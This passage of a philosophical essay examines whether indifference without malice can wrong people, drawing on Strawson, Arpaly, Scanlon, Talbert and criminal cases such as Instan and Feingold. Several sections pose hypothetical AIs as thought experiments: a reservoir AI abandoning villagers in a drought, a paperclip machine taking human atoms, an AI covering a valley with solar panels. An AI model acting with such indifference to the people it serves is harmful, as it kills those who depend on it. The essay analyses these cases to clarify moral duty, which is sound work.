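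It is different if he sees her and acts as though the bench were empty. In *Invisibility* (2001), the philosopher Axel Honneth discussed Ralph Ellison's novel *Invisible Man*, whose black narrator is invisible because white people look straight through him. Honneth also mentioned nobles who undressed in front of their servants as if nobody else were there. The nobles saw their servants but withheld recognition, which people express with a nod, a smile or a greeting to show that they regard the other person as somebody who counts.

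According to *Directed Duties and Moral Repair*, human beings have an interest in recognition, and duties owed to particular people help to satisfy it. Because the victim is the proper person to receive an apology, she can get recognition that comes as close as possible to repairing the wrong. This gives a wrongdoer a strong reason to acknowledge his victim, but the man in the park has done nothing to the woman on the bench, so it gives him no reason to greet her.

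Honneth's examples don't establish a general duty to notice people either. The nobles denied a standing that their servants had, which Lillehammer calls negating indifference, and they did it to people who cooked their meals and made their beds. The passer-by doesn't deny anyone's standing. A duty of recognition is most plausible between people who already deal with each other, when one could reasonably take the other's silence as a judgment on his worth.

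Exclusion hurts. The psychologist Kipling Williams and his colleagues study it with Cyberball, an online game in which participants believe they are throwing a ball to other people, but a program controls the other players and can make them stop throwing to the participant. Williams, Cheung and Choi (2000), in *Cyberostracism*, tried an early version of the game on 1,486 people from 62 countries and varied how much the other players left them out. The more people were left out, the worse they felt, and the less they felt that they belonged or had any control. Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism*, pooled 120 Cyberball studies with nearly 12,000 participants and found a large average effect, of more than 1.4 standard deviations.

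But feeling hurt by exclusion does not show that anyone has done wrong. In *How Low Can You Go?* (2004), Zadro, Williams and Richardson told some participants in a ball-tossing game that they were playing with a computer. Exclusion lowered these participants' sense of belonging, control, self-esteem and meaningful existence about as much as it did for those who thought they were playing with humans. Yet presumably nobody thought the computer owed them the ball. Gonsalkorale and Williams (2007) found that exclusion hurt even when participants thought the other players belonged to the Ku Klux Klan, though few people want the Klan's company and nobody has a right to it.

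People apparently feel left out before they have considered who is leaving them out and why, so the feeling is poor evidence that anyone has broken a duty. A person can also be wronged without feeling it, as when a man never learns that his friends have been reading his letters aloud for fun. The pain of being left out still matters as a harm. Someone who knows that a small gesture would spare another person an unhappy afternoon has a reason to make it, though not always a duty.

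### Failing to rescue someone at small cost

The next day, the same woman is lying face down in a shallow pond. The man could pull her out and would only get his shoes wet. He sees her, doesn't care, and walks on.

He would probably have broken no law in much of the English-speaking world. CLIC's *Rescuers*, a guide to the law of Hong Kong, gives the usual common-law rule that a person is generally not liable merely for failing to rescue. A special relationship or an assumption of responsibility can create an exception. One argument for treating omissions more leniently is that duties to act restrict people's liberty more than duties to refrain. That may be a good reason not to hold the man legally liable, but it does not show that he behaved acceptably.

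Almost everyone would say that he did wrong, and there are good reasons to think he also wronged *her*. If somebody else pulls her out in time, she may well resent the man who walked on, and nobody could forgive him on her behalf. Her interest in living far outweighs his interest in dry shoes. He also wronged her on Fornaroli's account, since he gave her life no weight in his decision. A utilitarian can agree, because the man gave her welfare too little weight and she nearly died as a result.

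It is harder to say that ignoring someone wrongs them when there is no definite victim. A rich man who never gives to charity may be failing in a duty to help people in need. But he could have helped any of several million people, though not all of them, so it is unclear which of them he has wronged. Having many possible rescuers also raises a doubt. If fifty people are standing round the pond, perhaps their duty is only to make sure that one of them goes in. Neither doubt arises when there is one rescuer and one victim.

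Whether failing to save someone wrongs them also depends on the rescuer's risk, knowledge and role. Nobody has to jump into a raging torrent to save a stranger. A man who never saw a drowning woman has not refused to save her, but a lifeguard who never saw her would have failed her, because it was his job to look.

### Neglecting someone in one's care

On 4 February 1893, English judges upheld the manslaughter conviction of a woman named Instan, who had done nothing to help her dying aunt. Instan lived with the aunt, who was 73 and whose money paid for their food. For the last twelve days of her life, the aunt had gangrene and could not move, and only Instan knew. Instan kept taking in food but apparently gave her aunt none of it, and she did not send for a doctor. The case's entry in ICLR's index of the English law reports, *The Queen v Instan*, lists later judgments that cite it, including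 a 1993 decision about withdrawing treatment from a man in a persistent vegetative state.

Lord Coleridge, the Lord Chief Justice, admitted that no earlier case directly addressed the question. He said that not every moral obligation involves a legal duty, but that Instan had "a moral obligation to the deceased" and that this gave rise to a legal duty towards her. Coleridge was plainly describing a wrong done to the aunt, because Instan owed the duty to her. That is so even though the state prosecutes manslaughter on behalf of the public, and a victim who survives such neglect cannot call off the prosecution.

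Indifference would have been enough to make Instan guilty, because she had taken charge of the food and her aunt could get it only through her. The judges therefore did not need to decide whether she wanted her aunt to die, was frightened or squeamish, or simply did not care. A neighbour who heard the aunt's groans through the wall and ignored them would also have behaved badly, and may have wronged her, but he had not made her depend on him for food.

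People can also take on such duties by contract or by creating a danger. In 1902 a court convicted a man of manslaughter because his contract required him to shut the gate at a level crossing, he had left it open, and a train had hit a hay cart. In 1983 the House of Lords considered the case of a man who had fallen asleep while smoking, woken to find his mattress smouldering, and moved to another room. The Lords held that he had a duty to do something about the fire because he had started it.

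### An AI that leaves people alone

Imagine a superintelligence that can have duties. It doesn't care about people, but it also doesn't want anything they need. It builds its factories in the asteroid belt and doesn't answer messages. To keep the case simple, suppose its wants will never change.

The AI's silence wrongs nobody. People might be deeply hurt at being ignored, as they are in Cyberball, and scientists would regret losing what it could have taught them, but they have no right to its conversation. Honneth's argument gives them little claim to it, because the AI shares no daily life with them in which it would owe them a greeting. Most of what it owes them is restraint. It must not take the sunlight or water they depend on, break any agreement it has made with them, or throw rocks without checking where they will land. If justice rests on a shared practice and the AI has never joined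 one, it does not owe them even this restraint. Some people will take that as a further reason to reject Hume's answer.

The hard question is whether failing to rescue someone wrongs them. Suppose the AI sees a comet heading for the Earth and could push it aside with less effort than it spends on a single factory. It is in the same position as the man at the pond, but with several billion lives at stake. If he wrongs the woman by walking on, then the AI wrongs each of those people by letting the comet hit, and an AI cannot fulfil its duties to people just by keeping out of their way.

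An extremely powerful AI could do almost anything with little effort. It could perhaps cure malaria, then tuberculosis, then heart disease. If it had to prevent every harm it easily could, it would end up running human life, which many people would not want. They could refuse its help, as a patient may refuse a doctor's, but they would be unlikely to agree about what to refuse. It seems reasonable to say that the AI owes people rescue from catastrophes they cannot avert themselves, but not a steady supply of improvements. Malaria is a hard case for this distinction, because it kills hundreds of thousands of people a year who would welcome the help.

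The case is clearer when people already depend on the AI. The system that runs the reservoirs is in Instan's position, because it has taken charge of the water and the villagers have no other supply. It may be free to give up the job, but only after handing the pumps over to somebody who can work them. If it left for the asteroids during a drought without telling anyone, it would wrong the villagers who died of thirst, even though it never wished them harm.

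## How blame and criminal law treat harm done without malice

Imagine a human engineer runs the reservoirs. During the drought he stops the pumps to the hill village, because somebody has to watch them while they run and he wants to go fishing. Three people die of thirst. He had nothing against them and would have been just as happy if rain had saved them. Nobody would think this clears him, and a prosecutor would not have to prove that he wanted anyone dead. Philosophers have tried to explain why people like him are to blame, and judges have had to decide how severely to punish them.

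### What resentment responds to

In *Freedom and Resentment*, P. F. Strawson (1962) pointed out that if someone treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much whether he did it by accident while trying to help you or because he despises you, but you will resent it much more in the second case. People care a great deal about the attitudes that others' actions show, and Strawson listed indifference alongside contempt and malevolence as attitudes that hurt us. He thought that we demand some goodwill from the people we deal with, or at least that they not treat us with ill will or "indifferent disregard". When they fail to meet this demand, we feel resentment, onlookers feel indignation on our behalf, and wrongdoers who accept the demand feel guilt.

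Strawson explained excuses in the same way. Mason (2013), in *Attitudes, Reactive*, imagines a stranger on a crowded bus who steps on your toe. If the bus swerved and threw her against you, your toe still hurts, but you have no reason to resent her. Pleas such as "I was pushed", "I didn't know" and "I had no choice" show that she could have caused the injury while having as much regard for you as she should.

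Other pleas, such as "he's only a child", are exemptions. If we accept one, we stop making the usual demand of that person, either for a while or for good. We then take what Strawson called the objective attitude, and think about how to manage, treat or avoid him. Strawson said we can fight such a person but cannot quarrel with him. A machine that could not grasp moral reasons might also be exempt.

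The engineer is an adult, and he has no excuse. Ignorance might have excused him, but he knew the village had no other water. Saying he didn't care does not help him, because his indifference is exactly what the dead villagers' families resent.

Still, people's resentment may be unjustified. Strawson wanted to show that blame could survive the discovery that every event has a cause, and he relied partly on how deeply people are committed to feelings like resentment. Russell, in *Free Will and Moral Sentiments*, objects that a natural tendency to feel resentment does not show that any particular instance is justified.

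In *Taking the Straight Path. P.F. Strawson's Later Work on Freedom and Responsibility*, De Mesel (2022) pieces together a more direct answer from Strawson's later replies to critics. In 1995 Strawson withdrew one of the lecture's arguments and set out what it takes to act responsibly. Nothing may compel the agent, he must have the means and the opportunity to do something else, and ideally he knows what he is doing. The engineer meets all of these conditions. De Mesel suggests that they matter because an act that fails them cannot express good will, ill will or indifference.

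### An argument for blaming the indifferent

Later philosophers developed Strawson's remarks into *quality-of-will* theories, on which blame depends on the regard or disregard for others that a person's conduct expresses. Clancy (2017), in *What Counts as Desiring the Actual Good?*, lays out the reasoning behind them, which comes to this:

1. A good person cares about certain things, including whether other people live or die.
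2. Someone who does not care about this at all has a serious moral fault.
3. A person is to blame for a wrong act if the act reflects a fault of this kind.
4. Some wrong acts reflect indifference to whether other people live or die.
5. Therefore people can be to blame for such acts even if they wished nobody any harm.

Clancy's example is someone who stands by and watches a child drown. An equally indifferent person who never comes across a drowning child has the same fault but has not yet done anything to be blamed for.

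The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Arpaly, in *Moral Worth*, supports it with the case of Jeanne, who is rude to Joseph and hurts his feelings. If Jeanne grew up in a place where people say "shut up" all the time and nobody minds, she is not to blame. If she has had a long day and says whatever comes into her head, she is to blame, because the fact that Joseph would be hurt should have stopped her and did not. If she enjoys hurting people, that is worse still. Jeanne is indifferent in the second version, and her motive there, letting off steam, is innocent in itself, like wanting to go fishing or to make paperclips.

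It can be hard to tell which Jeanne one is dealing with. Arpaly's *Quality of Will and (Some) Unusual Behavior* describes a historian, Amina, who forgets to answer a colleague's email. The colleague says that Amina would have remembered if the email had come from someone famous. The department secretary replies that Amina forgets famous people's emails too, and loses her own cheques. They disagree about Amina, but both assume that she is to blame only if she forgot because she didn't care. Arpaly suggests checking whether a person makes the same mistakes when her own interests are at stake, though this won't work on people who neglect themselves. If the engineer has never let his own taps run dry, that is some evidence that he didn't care about other people's.

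Arpaly uses "moral indifference" for any shortage of the concern a person ought to have, from not bothering with an email to murdering for money. The term therefore covers many people who give others' interests some weight but too little. But it applies only to agents who can conceive of the thing they don't care about. Her cats have no idea what property is, so they are not morally indifferent to the fact that the computer they are damaging is hers.

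Some legal theorists reject the third premise as it stands. Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan argue that people are culpable only for risks they know about, since they have no control over the others. Ingram opposes this view in *The Good, the Bad, and the Klutzy*. Antony Duff also objects to it, arguing that someone may fail to notice a risk because he is indifferent to the people who bear it. One compromise is to trace the blame to an earlier choice. A climber who saw last week that her rope was weak but left it in her bag may be to blame when it snaps, even if she had forgotten about it by then. Ingram accepts this but notes that many careless acts involve no such earlier choice.

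This dispute matters for judging the driver who reads his phone, and it would matter for judging the blind AI in the valley. It doesn't matter for judging the engineer or the watchful AI, because both know what will happen. Even Alexander and Ferzan would hold the engineer culpable.

Arpaly and Clancy think that someone who sincerely believes his victims don't matter can still be to blame, because praise and blame depend on whether a person cares about what is actually good, whatever he believes about it. Huckleberry Finn helps his friend Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong. Arpaly thinks he deserves praise, at least if he does it because he has come to see Jim as a person like himself. By the same reasoning, Clancy thinks that a war criminal who believes in his cause is still to blame, because death and suffering are bad and he is not averse to them. The dismissive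 AI's theory that its victims don't matter would then not excuse it. This seems harsh on a person who grew up hearing nothing but the theory, and critics are most likely to resist this part of these views.

### Whether the motive changes the act

One might accept that the engineer's indifference reflects badly on him but deny that it affects whether he acted wrongly. John Stuart Mill held this view. In a passage that Arpaly quotes, he says that the motive does not affect the morality of the act, though it greatly affects our opinion of the agent.

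T. M. Scanlon (2008), in *Moral Dimensions*, defends a modern version. According to Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, Scanlon separates whether an act is permissible from what it means that someone was willing to do it for his reasons. If a man breaks a promise for selfish reasons, the act is normally wrong because he promised, and his selfishness is a separate fault in how he decided. Someone can also do the right thing for bad reasons. Gibbard, in *Shoulds and Shouldn’ts*, a review of Scanlon's book, imagines a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture purely for the good publicity. The tyrant does what morality requires but deserves no admiration for it.

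Scanlon sees blame as a response to what an action means. To blame someone is to conclude that his reasons reveal attitudes that damage his relations with other people, and to change one's own attitude to him accordingly. This need not involve anger. A friendship might just become an arrangement of mutual convenience. If the villagers discovered that the water company's AI had only ever given weight to their payments, they would be sensible to stop thinking of it as a friend and dig their own well, even if it had done nothing impermissible.

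Mill's and Scanlon's point is a good one, but it doesn't excuse indifference. If motives don't affect whether an act is wrong, neither does the absence of malice. Stopping the pumps is wrong because people will die without water, whether the engineer hates them or wants to catch trout.

Lillehammer doubts that the separation always works. Suppose I truthfully tell your friends, in front of you, that the judges threw you out of the first round of a talent contest in disgust, and I do it only to humiliate you. My aim seems to be part of what makes this wrong, because without it the act would not be deliberate humiliation. Markoč (2016) defends the opposing view that our intentions are never in themselves a reason why an act is permitted or forbidden.

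If Lillehammer is right, some wrongs require a certain aim. Most of them seem to require hostility. Strawson mentioned "studied indifference" alongside insults, but a host who makes a show of ignoring one guest all evening is not indifferent to him, because he wants the guest to notice.

### Harm intended and harm foreseen

People who cause harm without malice often say that they never meant it to happen. The *doctrine of double effect* gives this plea a precise form. In the traditional version that Lillehammer describes, an act with both good and bad effects is permissible if it meets four conditions:

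- the act is good, or at least neutral, in itself;
- the agent does not directly intend the bad effect;
- the bad effect is not what directly causes the good one;
- the good effect is important enough to excuse the bad one.

In the usual example, a pilot bombs an arms factory, knowing that the explosion will kill a hundred people who live next door. A terrorist kills a hundred people to frighten their government into surrender. The terrorist's plan depends on the deaths, while the pilot's would work just as well if the neighbours survived. Neither needs to feel malice, since even the terrorist wants the deaths only as a means.

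The watchful AI, which covers the valley with solar panels, resembles the pilot because an empty valley would suit it equally well. It can therefore satisfy the second and third conditions, but it fails the fourth, since extra electricity does not excuse killing the inhabitants. An agent that gives people's lives no weight cannot be guided by the fourth condition and would satisfy it only by luck. So the moral doctrine most lenient towards unintended harm does not excuse indifference. The doctrine is less lenient still with the machine in Yudkowsky's remark, which has a use for people's atoms and not just for the ground they stand on. Even if that machine intended only to take people's bodies apart, few defenders of the doctrine would accept that the deaths were a mere side effect.

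Scanlon thinks the doctrine appeals to people because they confuse his two questions. When the pilot's commander asks whether the raid is permissible, he should consider the factory and the people next door, not his own intentions. On this view, the neighbours' deaths can make the raid wrong even though nobody intends them.

### Recklessness and "extreme indifference"

English judges traditionally defined murder as killing with "malice aforethought", but they never required spite. A robber who shot a guard he had never met had malice in this sense. In 1962 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the Model Penal Code as a pattern for state legislatures. The Code avoids the phrase "malice aforethought" and distinguishes killings mainly by the killer's state of mind. It would probably apply as follows to several drivers who kill a woman on the mountain road.

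| State of mind | What the driver does | Crime |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | He waits for her and runs her over because he wants her dead | Murder |
| Knowledge | She is blocking the road and he is late, so he drives over her, practically certain that she will die | Murder |
| Recklessness with extreme indifference | He races through a crowd of walkers for fun, aware that he may well kill one | Murder |
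| Recklessness | He overtakes on a blind bend, aware of the danger | Manslaughter |
| Negligence | He reads his phone and never thinks about the danger, though he should | Negligent homicide |

The second driver is most like the paperclip machine. He doesn't want the woman to die, and would have been pleased to find the road clear. Lawyers often discuss a man who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance on his cargo, and who would be delighted if all the passengers survived. Under the Code, the bomber is as much a murderer as someone who bombs the plane out of hatred.

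Someone is *reckless* if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A reckless killing is normally manslaughter, but it is murder if the circumstances show "extreme indifference to the value of human life". The drafters thought some risk-taking was as blameworthy as killing on purpose, and they let juries decide when indifference is extreme.

That phrase could describe the killer's mind or only the danger he created. Courts in New York, where the statutes use the words "depraved indifference", have adopted each reading at different times. In *People v. Register* (1983), a man who had been drinking heavily shot three people in a bar, killing one. The state's highest court, the Court of Appeals, held that depraved indifference depended on how grave the risk was, so his drunkenness could not disprove it.

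The court overruled that decision in *People v. Feingold* (2006). Feingold had tried to kill himself in his Manhattan flat by sealing the door, turning on the gas and taking tranquillisers. A spark later set off an explosion that wrecked neighbouring flats, though nobody was seriously hurt. The trial judge convicted him of first-degree reckless endangerment, which requires depraved indifference, though she made clear that she did not think his state of mind was depraved. A divided Court of Appeals held that depraved indifference is a mental state that prosecutors must prove. It reduced the conviction to second-degree reckless endangerment, which requires only recklessness.

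The judges drew on an earlier case, in which they had described a person who "simply doesn't care whether grievous harm results or not". Feingold knew that gas might explode and went ahead, so he gave his neighbours' safety too little weight, but he may still have given it some. A man in despair may fail to act on a concern he still has, much as Milo's weak person does.

New York courts also separate indifference from the wish to kill. In *People v. Gonzalez* (2004), a man walked into a barber's shop, shot another man in the chest and head, then leaned over and shot him several more times. The Court of Appeals threw out his conviction for depraved indifference murder because somebody who does this cares very much whether his victim dies. The ruling meant that prosecutors had picked the wrong kind of murder, not that he was less guilty than an indifferent killer.

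In *Northington v. State* (1981), Alabama's Court of Criminal Appeals reversed a mother's conviction for murder by extreme indifference to human life. She had let her five-month-old daughter starve to death. The court accepted that she had shown extreme indifference to her daughter's life, but held that the crime required indifference to human life in general.

The ruling would be bizarre as a moral judgment. The baby had a complaint against her mother regardless of how the mother felt about strangers, and the English judges who convicted Instan never asked whether she neglected anyone besides her aunt. The ruling makes more sense as a way of sorting crimes, because judges developed this kind of murder largely for people who fire into crowds or throw heavy objects off roofs without caring whom they hit. Someone who kills a particular person may instead be guilty of intentional murder or manslaughter.

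Other courts have not applied Alabama's rule. In *People v. Kibbe* (1974), two men robbed a very drunk companion and left him without his glasses on a dark, snowy road, where a truck hit and killed him. New York's Court of Appeals upheld their murder convictions, although the men had endangered only their victim.

### The chairman who did not care

Judges and philosophers may think about indifference differently from other people. For *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), the philosopher Joshua Knobe gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories. In one, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits but harm the environment. The chairman says that he doesn't care at all about the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and the environment suffers.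 The other story is the same except that the programme helps the environment.

Of the people who read the first story, 82% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read the second said that he helped it intentionally. Knobe then asked 42 people about a lieutenant who wanted to capture a hill and did not care what happened to his soldiers. When his order sent them into the line of fire, 77% said that he put them there intentionally, but when it took them out of the line of fire, only 30% said that he did so intentionally. Across the two experiments, people gave the chairman and the lieutenant an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame when they caused harm and 1.4 out of 6 for praise when they helped.

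The result has held up well. The Many Labs 2 project (2018), in which laboratories around the world repeated well-known psychology experiments, tested the chairman story on almost 8,000 people and found a larger difference than Knobe had. The effect may not be universal, however. Robbins, Shepard and Rochat (2017) found that it varied a good deal across eight cultures. In rural communities in Samoa and Vanuatu it was reversed, and people were more likely to call the good side effect intentional than the bad one.

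Researchers disagree about why this happens. Knobe thinks moral judgments help determine what people count as intentional. Others think people exaggerate the chairman's intent because they are angry with him, or that they avoid saying "he didn't do it intentionally" because it sounds like an excuse. Edouard Machery argues that people see the harm as something the chairman accepted in order to get his profit, and that this need not involve moral judgment. In Machery's example, a man who wants a large smoothie learns that it now costs a dollar more and says he doesn't care. Most people say he paid the extra dollar intentionally. They are much less likely to say he intentionally got a free souvenir cup he didn't care about.

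Steve Guglielmo and Bertram Malle let people choose among several descriptions of what the chairman did. Most said he "knowingly" harmed the environment, and hardly anyone chose "intentionally". This suggests that people confuse foreseeing harm with intending it less than it seemed from their answers to Knobe's yes-or-no question.

None of these explanations clears the chairman of blame, and the ratings of praise and blame are more informative here than the argument about the word "intentionally". Both chairmen have the same attitude, but Arpaly's theory predicts that people will judge them differently. On her theory, a person deserves praise only if he responds to the reasons that make an act right, but he can deserve blame just for ignoring the reasons that make it wrong. The helpful chairman ignored the good he was doing, so he gets no credit for it.

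### Whether indifference is better than malice

Arpaly holds that malice is worse than indifference, other things being equal. A malicious Jeanne treats the pain her remark will cause Joseph as a reason to make it, while an indifferent Jeanne merely fails to treat it as a reason to keep quiet. Arpaly's view seems right for small wrongs with similar results. Indifference is also less bad when a person doesn't fully understand what he is doing, or when grief or exhaustion has temporarily numbed him.

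Indifference can be worse than malice, because malice can be quite limited. A man who practises the trumpet at midnight to annoy his neighbour may be the first to run into her house when it catches fire. Someone indifferent to her life would let her burn if he preferred to do something else. Arpaly therefore thinks that the indifference of a person who would kill for profit is much worse than the malice of a boss who enjoys unnerving his staff.

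Indifference seems about as bad as malice when the agent knows people will die, could easily avoid it, and goes ahead for a trivial reason. The engineer who went fishing is hardly better than one who stopped the pumps because he hated the village. Some people would even think him worse, since a man who kills out of revenge at least believes he has a grievance against his victim.

The number of deaths cannot settle the comparison. If one of Feingold's neighbours had been leaning against the wrong wall, she might have died, but his attitude to her would have been the same. A poisoner whose victim spills her tea is more to blame than a careful surgeon who kills a patient through an innocent mistake. Outcomes affect punishment, since a reckless driver who kills someone usually receives a longer sentence than one who only hits a tree. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether that is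 fair, but even those who defend it do not think that harm alone measures guilt. A machine that killed everyone on Earth to use their atoms would do more harm than all the murderers in history. Yet it would not be wicked at all if it cannot have duties, and even if it can, it might be less wicked than a man who poisons his aunt out of spite.

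## Whether an agent that cannot grasp moral reasons can wrong anyone

The engineer who went fishing could have seen the villagers' thirst as a reason to stay at the pumps. Some agents may be unable to see any such reason, however long they think about it. Strawson thought we stop making moral demands of people who lack a moral sense entirely. If an indifferent AI also lacks one, the case for blaming the engineer may not apply to it. Most of the philosophical debate about such agents has focused on psychopaths.

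The psychopath in this argument is idealised. He reasons well and knows what he is doing, but he lacks *moral competence*, the ability to recognise moral reasons and respond to them. He cannot see another person's pain as a reason not to hurt them. Suppose he robs a corner shop because he wants a beer and has no money, and he breaks the shopkeeper's arm because she is standing in front of the till. He knows it hurts her, and he would have left her alone if a policeman had been watching.

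### Three verdicts on the robber

In *Psychopaths and Symmetry*, Talbert (2021) places the main views on a spectrum. At one end, T. M. Scanlon, Angela Smith and Talbert himself think that the robber is cruel and that the shopkeeper may resent him as she would any other robber. At the other end, Dana Nelkin thinks that he is not even cruel, though he looks it, and that resentment is inappropriate. Gary Watson, who is between them, thinks the robber's cruelty is *attributable* to him because it reflects his own outlook. But he thinks the robber is not *accountable*, because he cannot take part in the exchange of moral demands and replies that would make sense of resentment.

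Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, denies that responsibility divides in this way. In her view, people are responsible for whatever reflects their judgments about reasons, because those are the things we can ask them to justify. It makes sense to ask the robber why he thought a beer was worth a broken arm, but not to ask him to justify his height or his heartbeat.

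Smith was replying to Shoemaker (2011), who distinguishes three kinds of responsibility. In one of Shoemaker's examples, George gives his wife Martha carnations every anniversary, despite her hints that she would like something else, and she is quietly disappointed. In another, she discovers that he has had several affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker thinks Martha holds George responsible in two different ways. Smith thinks he is responsible in the same way in both cases, and that the affairs are just much worse. She seems right about George. But George can understand Martha's complaint in both cases, so they do not settle whether a man who could never understand such a complaint would be responsible.

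In *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, Levy (2005) objects to any view on which an act deserves blame just because it reflects the agent's attitudes. Scanlon accepts that a person is not responsible for a temporary change of character caused by brain damage, but thinks that a permanent change can give him a new character for which he is responsible. Levy imagines a neuroscientist who changes a man for the worse and keeps the tissue she removed. On Scanlon's view, whether the man is to blame today could depend on whether she reverses the operation soon afterwards, and so perhaps on whether her fridge preserves the tissue. Levy concludes that someone can be a bad person without being blameworthy.

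### "Your pain is no reason"

Talbert's argument for resenting the robber starts from the robber's ability to judge that wanting a beer is a reason to rob a shop, and to act on that judgment. The robber also foresees that the shopkeeper will be in pain. If he goes ahead, he has in effect judged that her pain is no reason to stop. He cannot think "your moral standing doesn't count", but he needs no moral concepts to think "your pain doesn't count", and her pain matters morally to *her*. Talbert thinks this is enough disregard for her to resent.

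Watson's imaginary creature Psychlops is a problem for this argument. Psychlops can judge that something tastes good and that this is a reason to eat it, but it cannot grasp any other kind of consideration. If it eats you, it has also, in a way, judged that your death does not matter. Yet Watson thinks Psychlops is too simple to be malicious and is merely ferocious. If the robber differs from Psychlops, he must have something more than the bare ability to act on reasons.

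Watson thinks a psychopath can show more ill will than Psychlops. Psychopaths live among us as colleagues, competitors and relatives. They can wholeheartedly endorse the pain they cause and oppose other people's aims just because those are other people's aims. Talbert adds that they weigh a wide range of reasons, as most human beings do. Nelkin replies that none of this helps a psychopath see anyone else's interests as reasons, so it is not clear that he can show more ill will than Psychlops.

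Some of these differences do more to establish malice than indifference. An agent that opposes our aims as such is hostile to us, but the robber only wants a beer. The breadth of his reasoning is more relevant. He considers the camera, the distance to the door and how hard the shopkeeper might fight, but not her pain. This looks more like a judgment about her pain than anything Psychlops could make. But if he could never have considered her pain, Nelkin can still say that his skill with other reasons is irrelevant.

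### Trampling the grass

Nelkin objects that Talbert confuses a lack of respect with disrespect. A falling tree shows the shopkeeper no respect, but it does not insult her. Levy makes a similar point against Scanlon, who says that wrongdoers ignore or flout what they owe to others. Nobody can flout a requirement he does not grasp, and Levy cites the Oxford English Dictionary to show that the use of "ignore" to mean simply not knowing about something is obsolete. If the robber cannot grasp that he owes the shopkeeper a justification, he challenges her standing no more than a tsunami would.

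Shoemaker gives an example that puts the rest of us in the robber's position. Visitors arrive who believe that trampling grass wrongs the grass. Most people cannot see a bent blade as any reason to walk around a lawn. Even if the visitors are right, it seems odd to say that we show contempt for the grass by walking across it. We have never looked down on it, and we would cross gravel with the same attitude.

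Levy has a similar case, in which plants suffer when we cut them, a fact that science might discover in the future. He says people who pluck roses today are not to blame for cruelty, because they don't know they are hurting anything. The robber, however, knows that the shopkeeper is in pain. Finlay (2011), in *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, distinguishes being unaware of a fact from being aware of it but not realising that it is a reason. The rose-pluckers are unaware of a fact, which is a familiar excuse. Shoemaker's example is closer to the robbery, because the visitors could tell us exactly what our boots do to each blade of grass, and we might agree but still see no reason to keep off.

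Talbert could concede that we show no contempt for the grass and still hold that the visitors may object to us. He thinks the robber's act matters to the shopkeeper because of the importance she attaches to what the robber treats as irrelevant, and the visitors could say the same about us. The example is also hard to judge fairly. We feel innocent when we cross a lawn, but this may be because we are sure that grass doesn't matter, and in the example we have to suppose that it does. If the grass screamed and begged us to stop, and we heard the screams as mere noise, our innocence would be less obvious. The example shows that someone can give a thing no weight without holding it in contempt, but not that contempt is the only attitude a victim can resent.

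### The cheerful psychopath

Nelkin also argues from a supposed symmetry between cruelty and kindness. She imagines a psychopath who enjoys beer, cigarettes, car chases and seeing other people have a good time, and who may even enjoy giving them a good time himself. Nelkin thinks he is not kind, because a kind person acts for somebody's sake and he never does. If pleasure in someone's happiness isn't enough for kindness, then pleasure in someone's pain shouldn't be enough for cruelty. Cruelty must require something more, such as the judgment that the victim's moral standing is not a good enough reason to stop, and psychopaths cannot make that judgment.

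Talbert accepts the symmetry for the sake of argument but draws the opposite conclusion. He suspects that the beer and cigarettes prejudice us, so he imagines instead that the man likes poetry and opera and that the pleasures the man provides are good for people in the long run. Such a man is at least amiable, and something like gratitude seems appropriate. When a stranger does us a good turn and says that it was his pleasure, we don't necessarily stop being grateful, even if we believe him. The comparison is imperfect, because we normally assume that the stranger could also have helped us for our own sake.

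It may be better to reject the symmetry. Arpaly's theory blames the harmful chairman but gives the helpful one no credit. It would similarly allow that the cheerful psychopath fails to be kind while the robber is still to blame. Nelkin admits she is not sure what in cruelty corresponds to acting for someone's sake. The robber takes no pleasure in the broken arm, so the natural charge against him is callousness rather than cruelty. Callousness is an absence of concern, and it may not require a special motive as kindness does.

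### An ability that nobody used

Nelkin says that the blameworthy kind of indifference is possible only when "one is aware of something and still does not care". Talbert points out that this describes a person who understands a moral reason, not one who merely could have understood it. A second robber, with normal moral abilities, might break the shopkeeper's arm without thinking about right and wrong. He too would be unaware of the reason he is neglecting. If blame requires awareness, Nelkin cannot blame him or a great many ordinary wrongdoers. If it doesn't, she must explain why an ability he never used makes such a difference.

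One explanation is that it is fair to expect better of the second robber. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes Susan Wolf's example of JoJo, whose father, an evil dictator, raised him to be the same kind of sadist. JoJo tortures his subjects and is happy to be someone who does, and he cannot see that it is wrong. Wolf thinks it may be unfair to hold JoJo responsible, since he could not help having the wrong values. The robber could have thought again, so he does not have this defence.

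This is a good reply if blame is a kind of penalty, and philosophers disagree about whether it is. Gideon Rosen holds that resentment includes the thought that the wrongdoer deserves to suffer. Jada Strabbing holds that it includes the thought that the wrongdoer could have acted with a better will. Peter Graham holds that it involves only the thought that the wrongdoer has violated a moral requirement of respect. Talbert says that even if resentment in the strict sense does not fit the psychopath, a closely related emotion does, one that responds simply to the fact that a rational agent has deliberately and without justification set himself against our interests. The two sides are partly arguing about a word, but they still disagree about whether the shopkeeper's anger is a form of moral blame.

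In a later book, Shoemaker ties accountability to a kind of anger in which we demand that the wrongdoer take up the victim's point of view and acknowledge what he has done. A psychopath has too little empathy to do this, so there is no point in making the demand. In *Responsibility from the Margins*, a review of the book, Talbert (2016) objects that people are rightly angry with hardened Mafiosi whom they don't expect to reach, and with the dead, who cannot answer. But a Mafioso may have a dormant capacity for empathy, and a dead man may have had one when he did wrong. These cases show that anger can be appropriate when nobody expects a reply, but it is less clear that it can be appropriate towards someone who could never have given one.

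### The anthropologist

In *Psychopaths and blame*, Levy (2014) grants that blame might depend on the attitudes behind an act, but argues that a psychopath's attitudes are not bad enough to deserve much blame. On this view, the worst thing a wrongdoer can do is act against a moral reason that he recognises as one. The robber never registers such a reason, so he does not set it aside.

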